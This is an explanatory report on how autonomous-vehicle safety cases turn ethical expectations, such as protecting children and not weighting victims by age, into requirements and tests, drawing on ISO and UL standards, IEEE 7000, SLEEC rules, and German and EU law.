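# How ethical requirements become engineering requirements in autonomous vehicle safety cases

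## What a safety case is, and how an expectation reaches a test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a vehicle's driving while the system is on. Before a company puts an ADS on public roads, it has to give regulators, insurers and the public reason to believe that the system is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

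People expect drivers not only to avoid crashes but also to take care around children, show equal regard for everyone on the road and have a sensible attitude to the law. Engineers cannot program or test these expectations as people express them. They have to turn them into numbers, requirements and tests, and defend the result in the safety case.

The "stated use" includes a place and its conditions. Engineers call these the operational design domain (ODD), which the standard ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function". For a robotaxi, the ODD might be certain streets of one city, below a certain speed, in any weather but snow. Older machines have such limits too, but a pilot or driver notices the snow and decides what to do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that an ADS has nobody to make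 that decision. It must refuse a trip that would leave the ODD, and it must cope if the weather moves outside the ODD during a trip. A safety case that covers only behavior inside the ODD is therefore incomplete.

### The parts of a safety case

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the safety case to 1980s British rules on major accident hazards in the chemical industry, which required sites to have a written report arguing that their hazards were under control. It divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false, such as "the car can stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked vehicle". Evidence consists of analyses, inspections and test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

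Most claims worth making in a safety case are too large for a single test, so engineers split them until each piece rests directly on evidence. The claim about the child might split into three: the sensors detect a person within a certain time, the planning software keeps the speed low enough beside parked cars, and the brakes deliver a certain deceleration. Engineers can measure each of these, but they still have to argue that the three together are enough and state the context in which that holds, such as a dry road or working streetlights. Many teams draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, in which "goals" are claims, "strategies" explain how a claim splits, and "solutions" are items of evidence.

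Such arguments are usually inductive, meaning the evidence makes the claim more credible without proving it. For this reason Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, separate the risk argument, which traces how the developers reduced each risk, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. A track test with a child-sized dummy belongs to the risk argument, while the question of whether a dummy on a rail is a fair substitute for a running four-year-old belongs to the confidence argument. Loba and colleagues also observe that many manufacturers' public safety reports only imply their line of argument, and that the argument tree published by the trucking company Aurora comes without evidence for its claims. A safety case is one kind of assurance case, and some researchers now use the same structure to build ethics assurance cases.

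It also matters when a team writes the safety argument. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) say that the car industry has a widespread habit of "wrapping up", or assembling the argument at the end from whatever documents the project has produced. Such an argument tends to fit the available evidence and leave out claims for which nobody collected any. They propose developing the argument and the vehicle together from the concept phase onward. The work also continues after release. Wagner and Carlan attach indicators, such as near hits or perception failures, to the claims so that data from the road can show that a claim is false. If that happens, the operator may have to ground the fleet.

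### Four standards

Four documents shape what developers of an ADS must argue. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake controller. Developers grade each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest, based on the severity of the possible harm, exposure to it, and how far someone could control the situation. The grade determines which safety measures apply. Because the grading assumes a driver who has some control, it fits driverless cars poorly.

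ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as ISO 21448, covers hazards that exist even when nothing has broken. A camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun, or the specification may omit people on horseback. Developers must search for the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk, including from situations they have not thought of, meets criteria they set beforehand.

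UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600), in its third edition since 2023, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case and gives long lists of things that people writing one might have forgotten, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a procedure for building the argument. Its scope clause describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient". ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) gives guidance on design, testing and operation for systems of level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, and level 4, where the system drives without human help within its ODD. In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient on their own for levels 3 to 5 and recommend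 supplementing them with the two newer documents.

### The moral judgment inside the definition of safety

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 21448 adopts the same definition. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means physical injury to people. These are ordinary engineering terms, but unreasonable risk is defined in moral terms, as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen reproduce this wording, as do Loba and colleagues.

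Engineers can measure the probability and the severity, but not whether the result is acceptable. Under the definition, that depends on the morality of a society. The definition does not specify who judges this or what makes a moral concept "valid". *Risk Management Core* (2023) is slightly more specific in tying the moral concepts to the target market, which implies that the same car could be safe in one country and unsafe in another.

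In practice, the company tends to judge which risks are unreasonable. Wagner and Carlan, explaining the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448, write that this depends on the organization's "risk appetite", although they also want the criteria to match societal expectations. UL 4600 goes further. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, so whoever writes the case also sets the standard it has to meet. Regulators have tried to take back some of this judgment. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, find that both the UN regulation for level 3 systems and the EU regulation for level 4 systems treat a risk as unreasonable when it exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. This standard is more definite, but it doesn't specify how careful the driver has to be.

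Defining harm also involves a judgment. If the definition covers only the people a car might hit, a car that stops in front of a fire engine may count as having caused no harm. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen note that none of these definitely led to an injury.

### A child between parked cars

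An example shows how an expectation in ordinary language becomes a test. Nobody disputes that a vehicle should not run over a child who steps out between parked cars. As a general principle, this becomes something like "never drive so fast that you cannot stop within the distance you can see to be clear".

A principle of this kind needs an acceptance criterion, the condition that a measured or judged risk must meet before release. Suppose the criterion is that the car must not touch any child who appears 10 m or more ahead. The developers then derive a software requirement from it, in this case a maximum speed. They test the car by repeatedly moving a dummy out from behind a parked car 10 m ahead, and the records of those runs become evidence in the safety case.

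The requirement follows from the stopping distance, which is the distance the car covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. With d = 10 m, t = 0.5 s and a = 7 m/s², the highest permissible speed is 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. At that speed the car travels 4.4 m before it starts to brake and 5.6 m while braking.

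The formula is not in dispute, but each of its three inputs contains a decision about whose interests count for how much.

The developers assumed 10 m of sight, but children also step out 5 m ahead. A car traveling at 8.8 m/s (about 32 km/h) would cover nearly all of those 5 m before its brakes acted, and would hit the child at about 30 km/h. It would have to drive at 20 km/h to stop within 5 m. By choosing 10 m, the developers decided that the car need not prevent a collision with a child who appears closer than that.

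The half second includes the time the software takes to classify the object as a child. Perception software may rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% in the next. A car that brakes at the first sign of a pedestrian will often brake unnecessarily, but waiting for certainty delays its reaction. If the reaction takes a full second, the maximum speed falls to 24 km/h.

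Braking at 7 m/s² is hard braking on a good surface. It could throw a standing passenger to the floor of a shuttle, and it raises the risk of a collision from behind. With gentler braking of 5 m/s², the limit would be 28 km/h, so the car must drive more slowly to keep its occupants and the driver behind it safer and more comfortable.

All three depend on how much delay the child's safety is worth. Driving past a kilometer of parked cars takes 113 seconds at 8.8 m/s and 72 seconds at 50 km/h. Nolte and colleagues treat physical wellbeing and mobility as values that developers must balance, and they warn that an overly cautious car sacrifices mobility. The 8.8 m/s limit may still be reasonable, but someone who sees that number in a list of requirements, without the reasoning, cannot tell that anyone weighed safety against delay.

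### When the criterion is a rate

A track test examines one situation. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) call the risk in a single scenario microscopic and the average rate of harm that a technology brings to society macroscopic. They reconstruct the steps in ISO 21448 for macroscopic risk. Developers identify a hazardous behavior, choose a benchmark to compare it with, derive an acceptance criterion from the benchmark, translate the criterion into a validation target (a pass mark for a particular test method) and run the test.

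The worked example, from an annex to the standard, is automatic emergency braking. The system sometimes brakes without reason, and the vehicle behind may then hit the braking car. The annex requires that unintended braking be no more likely than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The average distance driven between those collisions is B = M/A, where M is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. A safety factor can make the criterion stricter.

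The annex derives a test distance from the criterion by assuming a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. A system that only just met the criterion, braking wrongly once every B kilometers on average, would complete a distance τ without any such event with probability e^(−τ/B). That probability falls below 5% once τ reaches about 3B. If B were a million kilometers, for illustration, the test fleet would have to drive three million without any unintended braking. For higher levels of automation, the same derivation gives distances too long for anyone to drive. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of shortening such tests and found none that could fully replace them.

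The choice of benchmark is a moral choice, and ISO 21448 lists several rationales for making it:

- *As low as reasonably practicable*: developers go on reducing the risk until further reduction is no longer feasible at a reasonable cost.
- *Minimum endogenous mortality*: the technology must add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
- *GAMAB* (from the French for "globally at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe as a comparable existing one.
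- *Positive risk balance*: automated driving must cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces.

The same car can meet one of these criteria and fail another. The annex does not state which one its braking example follows, but Betschinske and colleagues interpret it as positive risk balance. Koopman and Widen found that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise also emphasized this criterion most in their public messaging. Because positive risk balance applies to total harm, it would permit a fleet that killed fewer people overall than human drivers do but more children beside parked cars.

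### The translation gap

Both examples begin with something people want and end with something a test can measure, which is not the same thing. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call one part of this difference the semantic gap, which lies between people's implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification engineers build it from. They give three causes. Streets are too varied and changeable to describe completely. The systems themselves are complex and hard to predict. Decisions that used to rest on a human driver's interpretation and ethical judgment now pass to the machine, so somebody has to specify what a driving instructor could leave unsaid.

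Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves the difficulty of specifying behavior. A system can learn from examples what nobody manages to write down as rules, but its developers must then demonstrate that the learned behavior matches their intention, without a complete statement of that intention to compare it with. The methods that narrow the gap between specification and intention do so partly by reducing what developers intend the car to do. They work largely by restricting the car to mapped districts and fair weather, and by having it stop at the roadside when a situation becomes ambiguous.

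The translation gap is a broader term for the difference between an ethical expectation and what the requirement or test written for it measures. It includes the semantic gap but also covers the test, and it can exist even when the specification is complete and the car meets it. In the child example, the expectation is that the car will not run over children, but the test measures whether it stops for a dummy 10 m away on a dry track. A car could pass every run and still hit a child who appears at 5 m. Some of this gap is deliberate and defensible, because a car that could never hurt anyone would have to stand still. The problem is the part that nobody chose, or that somebody chose without recording the decision.

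Burton and colleagues describe two further gaps that concern what happens after an accident. In a responsibility gap, the people who made or ran the system helped cause the harm but do not deserve moral blame for it, because they lacked control over what the system did or sufficient knowledge of what it would do. In a liability gap, the injured person bears the loss because the law cannot assign it to the manufacturer, operator or user. All three gaps have the same causes, and a poor specification makes the responsibility and liability gaps worse, because it is hard to blame anyone for the car's behaviour when nobody could have stated what it ought to do.

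Burton and colleagues add, however, that a lack of knowledge is no excuse when the ignorance is negligent. A company that wrote 10 m into its requirements, knowing that children also step out at 5 m, had both control and knowledge. It may have had good reasons for the choice, and recording them in the safety case allows a court or a bereaved family to dispute them.

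## General methods for turning an ethical principle into requirements

Everyone accepts the principle behind driving slowly past parked cars. But developers also have to work from disputed principles, such as those for dividing risk between passengers and pedestrians, and from principles so broad that two engineers could derive different requirements from them. Researchers and standards bodies have published general methods that largely leave the choice of principle to the developer and focus on deriving requirements from it and documenting the derivation.

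### Ethics assurance cases

Menon and Alexander (2019), in *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that ordinary risk management has given engineers no mechanism for recording the ethical reasons for choosing one acceptable design over another. British law requires developers to reduce a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs of the same car can meet that requirement while exposing different people to the risk. For example, more sensitive object detection protects pedestrians but causes more needless braking, so choosing between two settings that both satisfy the law moves risk from one group of people to another.

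An ethics assurance case has the same parts as a safety case, but its top claim is that the car behaves, and will continue to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. Developers build the case in seven phases.

The first phase covers the developers. Menon and Alexander separate engineering ethics, the professional conduct of the people who build the car, from implemented ethics, the ethics embedded in what the car does. The developers have to show, for example with audit records, that they followed a code of conduct, because all the later evidence depends on their integrity. Serious concerns at this point can stop the project.

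In the second phase, they identify the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where the car will drive. A car near a school faces different norms from a car on a motorway. The norms are based on how people will expect an automated car to act there, which may differ from how human drivers act.

In the third phase, the developers translate the ethics into requirements. They first state the implemented ethics, citing regulations, public consultations or earlier designs, and justify why the statement is adequate even where ethical motives compete. They then write a risk profile, which describes how they balanced the risks and which increases they accepted in return for which reductions. Finally, they break the profile down into design and safety requirements. If the implemented ethics don't match the norms from the second phase, they repeat the third phase.

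The closest thing to a worked example is in the submitted draft of the paper, where Menon and Alexander start from the principle "avoid harming children". This principle matches an exposure profile, which prioritizes risks to a particular part of the population. The resulting requirement is to "choose components better able to detect and distinguish between children and adults".

A table in the draft pairs thirteen motives with risk profiles and possible design choices. In the entry about children, the motive is a company's fear for its reputation if its car is the first to injure a child, and the design choice is to favor children over adults when the car cannot avoid both. This goes well beyond the principle "avoid harming children", since many people who hold that principle would not agree that an adult should be hit instead. In two other entries, companies that could both truthfully say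 they put safety first make opposite choices about how sensitive detection should be. A company that wants fewer accidents of any kind adopts a steady driving style and accepts that the car will occasionally fail to identify an object. A company that wants fewer fatal accidents makes detection more sensitive and accepts more false alarms.

In the fourth phase, the developers build the car. In the fifth, they test it, and they must be able to trace each ethical requirement through the lower-level requirements to a test record. After a failure, they return to the third phase. The sixth phase begins after release, when the developers watch for unspecified behavior, which may arise because the software keeps learning or the surroundings have changed. If that behavior conflicts with the ethical requirements, they return to the second phase, since they may have to reconsider the norms. The seventh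 phase is withdrawal from service.

Menon and Alexander prescribe no ethical principles because they want the method to work with a range of ethical theories, although they assume compliance with human rights law. Another reason, given in the draft, is that they want the case to be able to represent all the ethics behind a design, not just the parts that stakeholders find palatable, so they let developers include self-interested motives. For example, a steady driving style may be acceptable even if the company adopted it to protect its reputation. They also argue that people can consent to a risk only if they know about it, so a company that puts passengers before pedestrians should make this clear to both.

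The method lets a reviewer trace a component back to the principle behind it. However, it depends on companies stating their motives candidly in a document that a court may one day read, and nothing in the seven phases would reveal that a company had substituted a nobler motive for the real one. The method also hasn't had a full trial. The revised paper drops the table of motives and leaves a taxonomy of risk profiles and a case study to future work.

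### IEEE 7000

An ethics assurance case starts from a principle, and IEEE's *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), known as IEEE 7000, covers the earlier work of finding out what people value. The standard, published by a professional association of engineers, applies to all kinds of systems, not only vehicles. According to IEEE's summary, managers and engineers consult selected stakeholders to elicit and rank ethical values. They then trace those values through the concept of operations (a description of how the system will work in use) into ethical requirements and a design based on ethical risk. arc42's *IEEE 7000-2021*, a summary on a software quality site, says that stakeholders settle conflicts between values during the ranking, through structured dialogue. The standard also stresses the commitment of top executives, because projects have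 to balance these values against time and budget.

In Compliance Magazine's *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into the Design Process* illustrates the idea with a hospital where a robotic device, rather than a doctor, entered a patient's room to deliver bad news. A geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a signal when something crosses it, could have alerted the patient's family beforehand. They could then have asked that the device give their father only minor reports. The requirement is technically simple, but engineers would be unlikely to think of it without asking families what mattered. A car company might similarly ask cyclists how much room they need to feel safe when a car overtakes, and write that distance into the requirements.

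The standard lists values to draw on, including care, fairness, politeness and respectfulness. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Waymo researchers, points out that not all of them apply to driving. The larger limitation is that the organization selects the stakeholders, so a developer can ask the wrong people even if it traces every value faithfully into the design.

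### ISO 39003

ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), known as ISO 39003, is specific to driving and suggests principles, which developers may replace with their own. It applies only to level 5 vehicles, which would drive themselves without being confined to an operational design domain (ODD), so it doesn't cover today's robotaxis. Companies certify themselves against it. In *Case Study 3*, Dorn, a member of the committee that wrote the standard, says it was originally meant to provide a method for identifying and evaluating ethical aspects, the aspects themselves, and the possible outcomes of decisions. After nine working drafts between 2019 and 2022, the published standard's scope clause covers only the aspects and excludes guidance on methodology and desired outcomes.

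ISO recommends that a company claiming compliance carry out an ethics assessment and state at the outset which ethical framework it is using. The assessment covers the company as a whole, the development team, the design process and the finished vehicle. For instance, assessors look at whether anyone on the board champions ethics and how much discretion individual programmers had in ethical decisions. They also check that ethical requirements can be traced through to implementation and verification.

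For the car's behavior, the standard goes from the abstract to the concrete in levels. The first level is values such as human dignity, and the second is eleven principles, including "first, do no harm". The third is maxims, an idea borrowed from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. A maxim is a general rule that names an action, the conditions for it and its purpose. The last and most concrete level is driving action policies, which are statements that must be true before the car may act.

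Developers put each maxim through eight checks. In one of the standard's examples, the maxim is to arrive sooner by cutting in ahead of another car in a queue whenever the other driver will probably yield. It fails because it takes advantage of drivers who follow the rules. Developers also check whether the maxim contradicts another maxim, and whether the person acting on it would still accept it in the place of the road user who bears the consequences.

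The resulting policies vary in how much guidance they give an engineer. One is that a car should "drive in a defensive and cautious manner that does not prioritize personal efficiency". Another reads, "Lane changes should only be done if there is an empty 'slot'". Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call such rules laudable but object that together they "provide little guidance for practical application". Waymo has an interest in the matter, as one of the companies that would have to apply such rules, but the text of the standard supports the objection. No test could show that a car had failed to be "defensive and cautious" until somebody defined those words. The lane-change policy is closer to a requirement, but the standard doesn't specify how large an empty slot must be. It also allows a looser policy, with a partially empty slot, where the strict one is infeasible. Where a developer would look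 for the conditions, the published text has the words "need criteria when DR6 is permissible", apparently an unresolved drafter's note.

A later, more practical part of the standard recommends "bright lines", which make it obvious whether the car has obeyed a rule. A car cannot easily judge whether it has time to overtake before its exit, so developers might forbid overtaking within 5 km of the exit. They might also allow an exception, such as letting the car inch into a congested roundabout after a five-minute wait. An engineer can program and test both. The standard does not derive either number from an ethical principle, so the developer still has to justify why "do no harm" requires a limit of 5 km.

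The standard also fails one of its own checks. It says that the car should limit harm to other road users even if this means breaking traffic law. But it bases this policy on the maxim of not surprising others, and explains that unlawful acts would be unforeseeable and should therefore not be allowed. The policy on making way for emergency vehicles has the same problem. Despite the disclaimer about outcomes, the standard also says that a car in an unavoidable collision should not decide by age, which would rule out the children-first design in Menon and Alexander's draft.

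### SLEEC rules and automatic checks

A committee with nine drafts behind it overlooked a contradiction between a policy and its own maxim. Software can find such contradictions if developers write the rules in a sufficiently strict form. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they express, have such a form. Each one states a default in the pattern "when this happens, then do that", to which developers can add a deadline with "within" and exceptions with "unless". A rule for the child beside parked cars might read:

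when ChildNearCurb and parkedCarsAhead then SlowTo20 within 2 seconds, unless vehicleCloseBehind then SlowGently

Names with a capital letter are events, and the others are measures, which are information the system can look up at any moment. By default, the car must slow to 20 km/h within two seconds of noticing the child. The exception protects the driver behind at some added risk to the child, and the word "unless" marks where the developers chose to accept that risk. They would still have to define "close".

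Suppose the developers add a second rule so that the car does not hold up emergency services:

when FireEngineApproaching then not SlowTo20 within 10 seconds

This forbids the car to slow to 20 km/h during those ten seconds. Each rule works alone, but if a child stands near the curb while a fire engine approaches from some way back, the car cannot obey both. Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, call this a situational conflict. The checking tool also finds vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation of another one. A third rule that made the car slow to 20 km/h within five seconds whenever a fire engine approached would be of this kind. The tool reports which rules clash and in what situation, but people have to decide which should give way. (Ranking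 traffic rules in advance is another way to settle such clashes.)

Silva Junior and colleagues also propose a way to derive the rules from values. Developers and stakeholders first choose a value and a proxy for it that is concrete enough to check. They turn the proxy into a goal and the goal into tasks with triggers, deadlines and obstacles. Software then translates the goals and tasks into SLEEC rules.

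Their medical case study is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs, with consent as the proxy for the patient's autonomy. The tool found that two rules conflict when a patient switches from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the tracking to stop, and the other requires it to go ahead within 300 seconds.

Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. Switching off the sensors would have compromised the system, so they agreed to anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it. They then deleted the requirement to restrict outdoor tracking when consent changes. Silva Junior and colleagues present this as evidence that their method supports negotiation, and it did reveal a conflict before anyone built the system. But a patient who had asked for less tracking would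 now get anonymized tracking instead, and the paper doesn't mention a patient taking part in the session.

It is also uncertain how well the approach would work on the road, because the checker takes measures such as vehicleCloseBehind as given, while a car's software has to estimate them. Rules that do not conflict can still produce the wrong action if the car does not recognize the child.

### Passengers before pedestrians

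Suppose a company adopts the principle that its car should protect passengers before pedestrians. Menon and Alexander cite a study in which potential customers preferred such cars, so an IEEE 7000 process that consulted mainly customers could rank this value first. An ethics assurance case would require the company to declare the priority and argue that it fits local norms, but the company would write the argument itself. The ISO 39003 check about changing places should expose the problem, since few passengers would accept the principle as pedestrians, but the company also carries out that check itself. A SLEEC checker would not flag the rules as long as they consistently favored passengers. None of these methods can establish that a principle is right, although a good record helps a regulator or the public reject a wrong one.

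A complete trace also doesn't show that the test captures the principle. A natural test of Menon and Alexander's requirement for components that tell children from adults is recognition accuracy. A company could buy the most accurate component available, pass the test and trace the result back to "avoid harming children". But if that component takes a full second to classify what it sees, instead of half a second, and no other requirement covers the delay, a car passing parked cars at 32 km/h will correctly identify a child who steps out 10 m ahead but still hit the child at about 28 km/h.

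## Germany's rule against weighing people by personal traits

European Union law bars developers from adopting the principle that a driverless car protects its passengers before pedestrians, however well they document their reasoning. It also bars them from weighing people by their personal traits when a car cannot avoid endangering somebody's life. The second prohibition began as an ethical rule in Germany in 2017, became German law in 2021 and entered EU law in 2022. Its wording changed at each step, and the EU's official guidance does not explain how to check compliance.

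### The ethics commission's rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of fourteen experts to write guidelines for automated driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the group, which included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, several of them about accidents that a car cannot avoid.

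Rule 5 requires developers to design cars to prevent such situations. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)". It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and forbids those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who have no part in it.

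Rule 9 is based on human dignity. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked commission member Christoph Lütge whether a car should hit a child or an older person. Lütge replied that the car should not decide by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable. In *Tod durch Algorithmus?* ("Death by algorithm?"), the legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) adds that if the law permitted algorithms to decide between lives, people could take this as approval of the idea that some lives are worth more than others.

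The commission did accept that software that minimizes the number of victims may be justifiable if it reduces the risk to every road user equally. When engineers write the software, nobody knows whom it will harm, so minimizing victims is at that point in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

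The condition of equal measure is hard to meet because a car that minimizes injuries will tend to steer away from groups, so people who usually walk alone benefit less than people who walk with others. The commission also refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It cited a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can only affect how many survive.

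### Three wordings

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act turns parts of these rules into technical conditions (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 2003, consolidated with later amendments). A driverless vehicle must have an accident avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not further weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

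EU Regulation 2022/1426 has a similar clause in its performance requirements for driverless vehicles. The table compares the three texts.

| | Ethics Commission | Road Traffic Act, section 1e | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the ban applies | Unavoidable accidents | Unavoidable danger to one human life or another | "unavoidable alternative risk to human life" |
| What it forbids | "any distinction" | "further weighting" (*weitere Gewichtung*) | "any weighting" |
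| Traits it names | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None | None |
| Numbers of victims | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| People outside the car | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Not mentioned | Their protection must not rank below that of people inside |

The most important change is from "distinction" to "weighting". A car draws a distinction by age if it recognizes an older pedestrian and estimates that a collision would injure them more severely. Its manufacturer could still argue that the software weighs injuries, not people, and so satisfies both laws.

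The laws also cover fewer situations than rule 9. Their clauses on personal traits apply only when lives are at risk, whereas rule 9 applies to any unavoidable accident, so it forbids a car from using age to choose whom to injure even if the injury would only be a broken leg. Neither clause includes rule 9's ban on offsetting victims, so a car that killed one person to save two would violate rule 9 but not the clauses. German constitutional law might still forbid it. The clauses also don't list the traits, so people can dispute what counts as one. Using a wheelchair clearly falls under "physical constitution" in rule 9, but under the clauses a manufacturer might claim that it is a way of getting around, not a personal characteristic.

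Under the EU regulation, the car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take the vulnerability of road users into account, which makes this dispute more likely. This fits with the ban if vulnerability means only that pedestrians have no vehicle body around them, but if it includes frailty, the car has to consider something closely related to age.

The EU regulation is clearer than the commission about whether passengers get priority. The commission gave the example of a car on a hillside road that can spare a group of children only by driving off a cliff with its occupant. It objected to a programmer deciding this for the occupant, and held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice their own life. But it also held that those who create a risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people, and it did not reconcile the two positions. The EU clause rules out a general priority for passengers,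 but it does not determine what the car should do in the cliff example.

A car with EU approval needs no separate German operating permit, but it must still meet the technical conditions of section 1e to drive in Germany, so both the German and EU wordings on personal traits apply to it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU rules in March 2026, mainly to allow automated valet parking in unlimited numbers, and did not change the clause on personal traits.

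### What an approval authority could check

The European Commission's research center has published voluntary guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities. The main document, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), covers the performance requirements. Its entry on emergencies, which includes the clause on personal traits, reads "No guidance included in this document as regards this paragraph." A first addendum covered safety management and remote management. A second, also titled *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), repeats the sentence. Because the guidance is voluntary, an authority can devise its own method.

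The authority has the legal powers to do so. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the manufacturer must analyze how the car makes decisions, including in emergency maneuvers, and must show inspectors its confidential analyses. The authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is logical and whether the car's functions implement it, and selects functions to test on a track. In Germany, the manufacturer must also make a binding declaration that the vehicle meets section 1e. Three checks seem natural, but each has a weakness.

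An inspector could first check that the perception software attaches no age or sex labels to the people it detects. This check is easy, but removing the labels could make the car more dangerous. A car needs to recognize children so that it can slow down for them, long before any accident is unavoidable, and the EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users to whom a car must respond appropriately. The check also misses proxies, which are permitted information that reveals forbidden information. The planner (the software that chooses the car's path) still receives each person's height and walking speed, because it has to predict where they will go. If it learned from recordings of human drivers who swerve harder for short pedestrians, it could favor children without receiving anyone's age.

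The inspector could also review the planner's cost function, the formula that scores each possible path so that the car can take the one with the lowest score. The part concerning people might look like this:

C = Σ wᵢ · pᵢ · sᵢ

For each person i, p is the probability that the car hits them, s is the expected severity of the injury and w is a weight. The inspector checks that w is the same for everyone. But s can still depend on age. Suppose the car must steer toward one of two pedestrians and is equally likely to hit whichever one it steers toward. An impact would have a 5% chance of killing the younger one and a 15% chance of killing the older one. With equal weights, the car steers toward the younger one.

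The manufacturer could defend this by pointing to the sentence on vulnerability, and a critic could attack it by pointing to the ban on weighting. An authority could require that s depend only on the impact speed and on whether a person has a vehicle around them. The car would then ignore age, at the price of more expected deaths. Either answer is a moral decision, and the regulation does not make it. (Algorithms that distribute risk among road users raise the same problem in ordinary driving.)

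Some cars have no such formula to review because they use an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making. A Japanese paper for UN regulators lists limited visibility into decisions among the concerns about these systems, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

That leaves testing the car's behavior with paired scenarios. The tester runs the same unavoidable collision twice, changing only the person, and compares what the car does. This can reveal a learned proxy, but only if the car's options carry nearly equal risk. Suppose the planner has a hidden weight of 1.1 for children and 1 for adults, and that all injuries would be equally severe. If the car drives straight on, it hits an adult with a probability of 0.60. If it swerves, it hits a second person with a probability of 0.50. The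 weighted risk of swerving is 0.50 if the second person is an adult and 0.55 if it is a child. Both are below 0.60, so the car swerves each time and passes the test. If the probability of hitting the second person were 0.56, the car would still swerve when that person was an adult, but the weighted risk for a child would be 0.616 and the car would drive straight on.

Small differences also take many runs to detect, because sensor noise makes the car's choices vary. If the car swerves toward an adult in 50% of runs and toward a child in 45%, a tester needs about 1,560 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs are practical only in simulation. However, many simulations give the planner a finished list of objects instead of camera images, which hides any bias that an end-to-end model has learned from such images.

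It is also hard to change only the person. A child is shorter than an adult and moves differently, so the car may detect the child later, and a difference in the result may come from unequal detection rather than from weighting. Giving both dummies the same height and gait removes this problem, but it also removes the cues that a proxy depends on. Paired tests on close calls, with realistic sensor data, are still the best of the three checks because they don't require anyone to understand the software, although they cover only the traits that somebody thought to vary.

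### The trolley problem

The clause on personal traits concerns a choice between victims, which philosophers call the trolley problem. In the version Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. IBTimes UK's *Driverless cars must kill animals and damage property before injuring humans* connects the German rules to this problem and to the Moral Machine, an online MIT experiment that asked people whom a driverless car should save.

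Some ethicists think such cases can inform design. A human driver reacts to an emergency by instinct, but engineers write a car's software months or years earlier and have time to think. Any planner that scores paths will also pick one when every path leads to a person. If nobody has considered that situation, the choice will depend on numbers that engineers set for other reasons. The cases also help to separate principles that usually lead to the same choice. The Ethics Commission used the trolley problem this way when it argued that programming is different because the victims are still unknown, and it allowed software that minimizes injuries overall for that reason.

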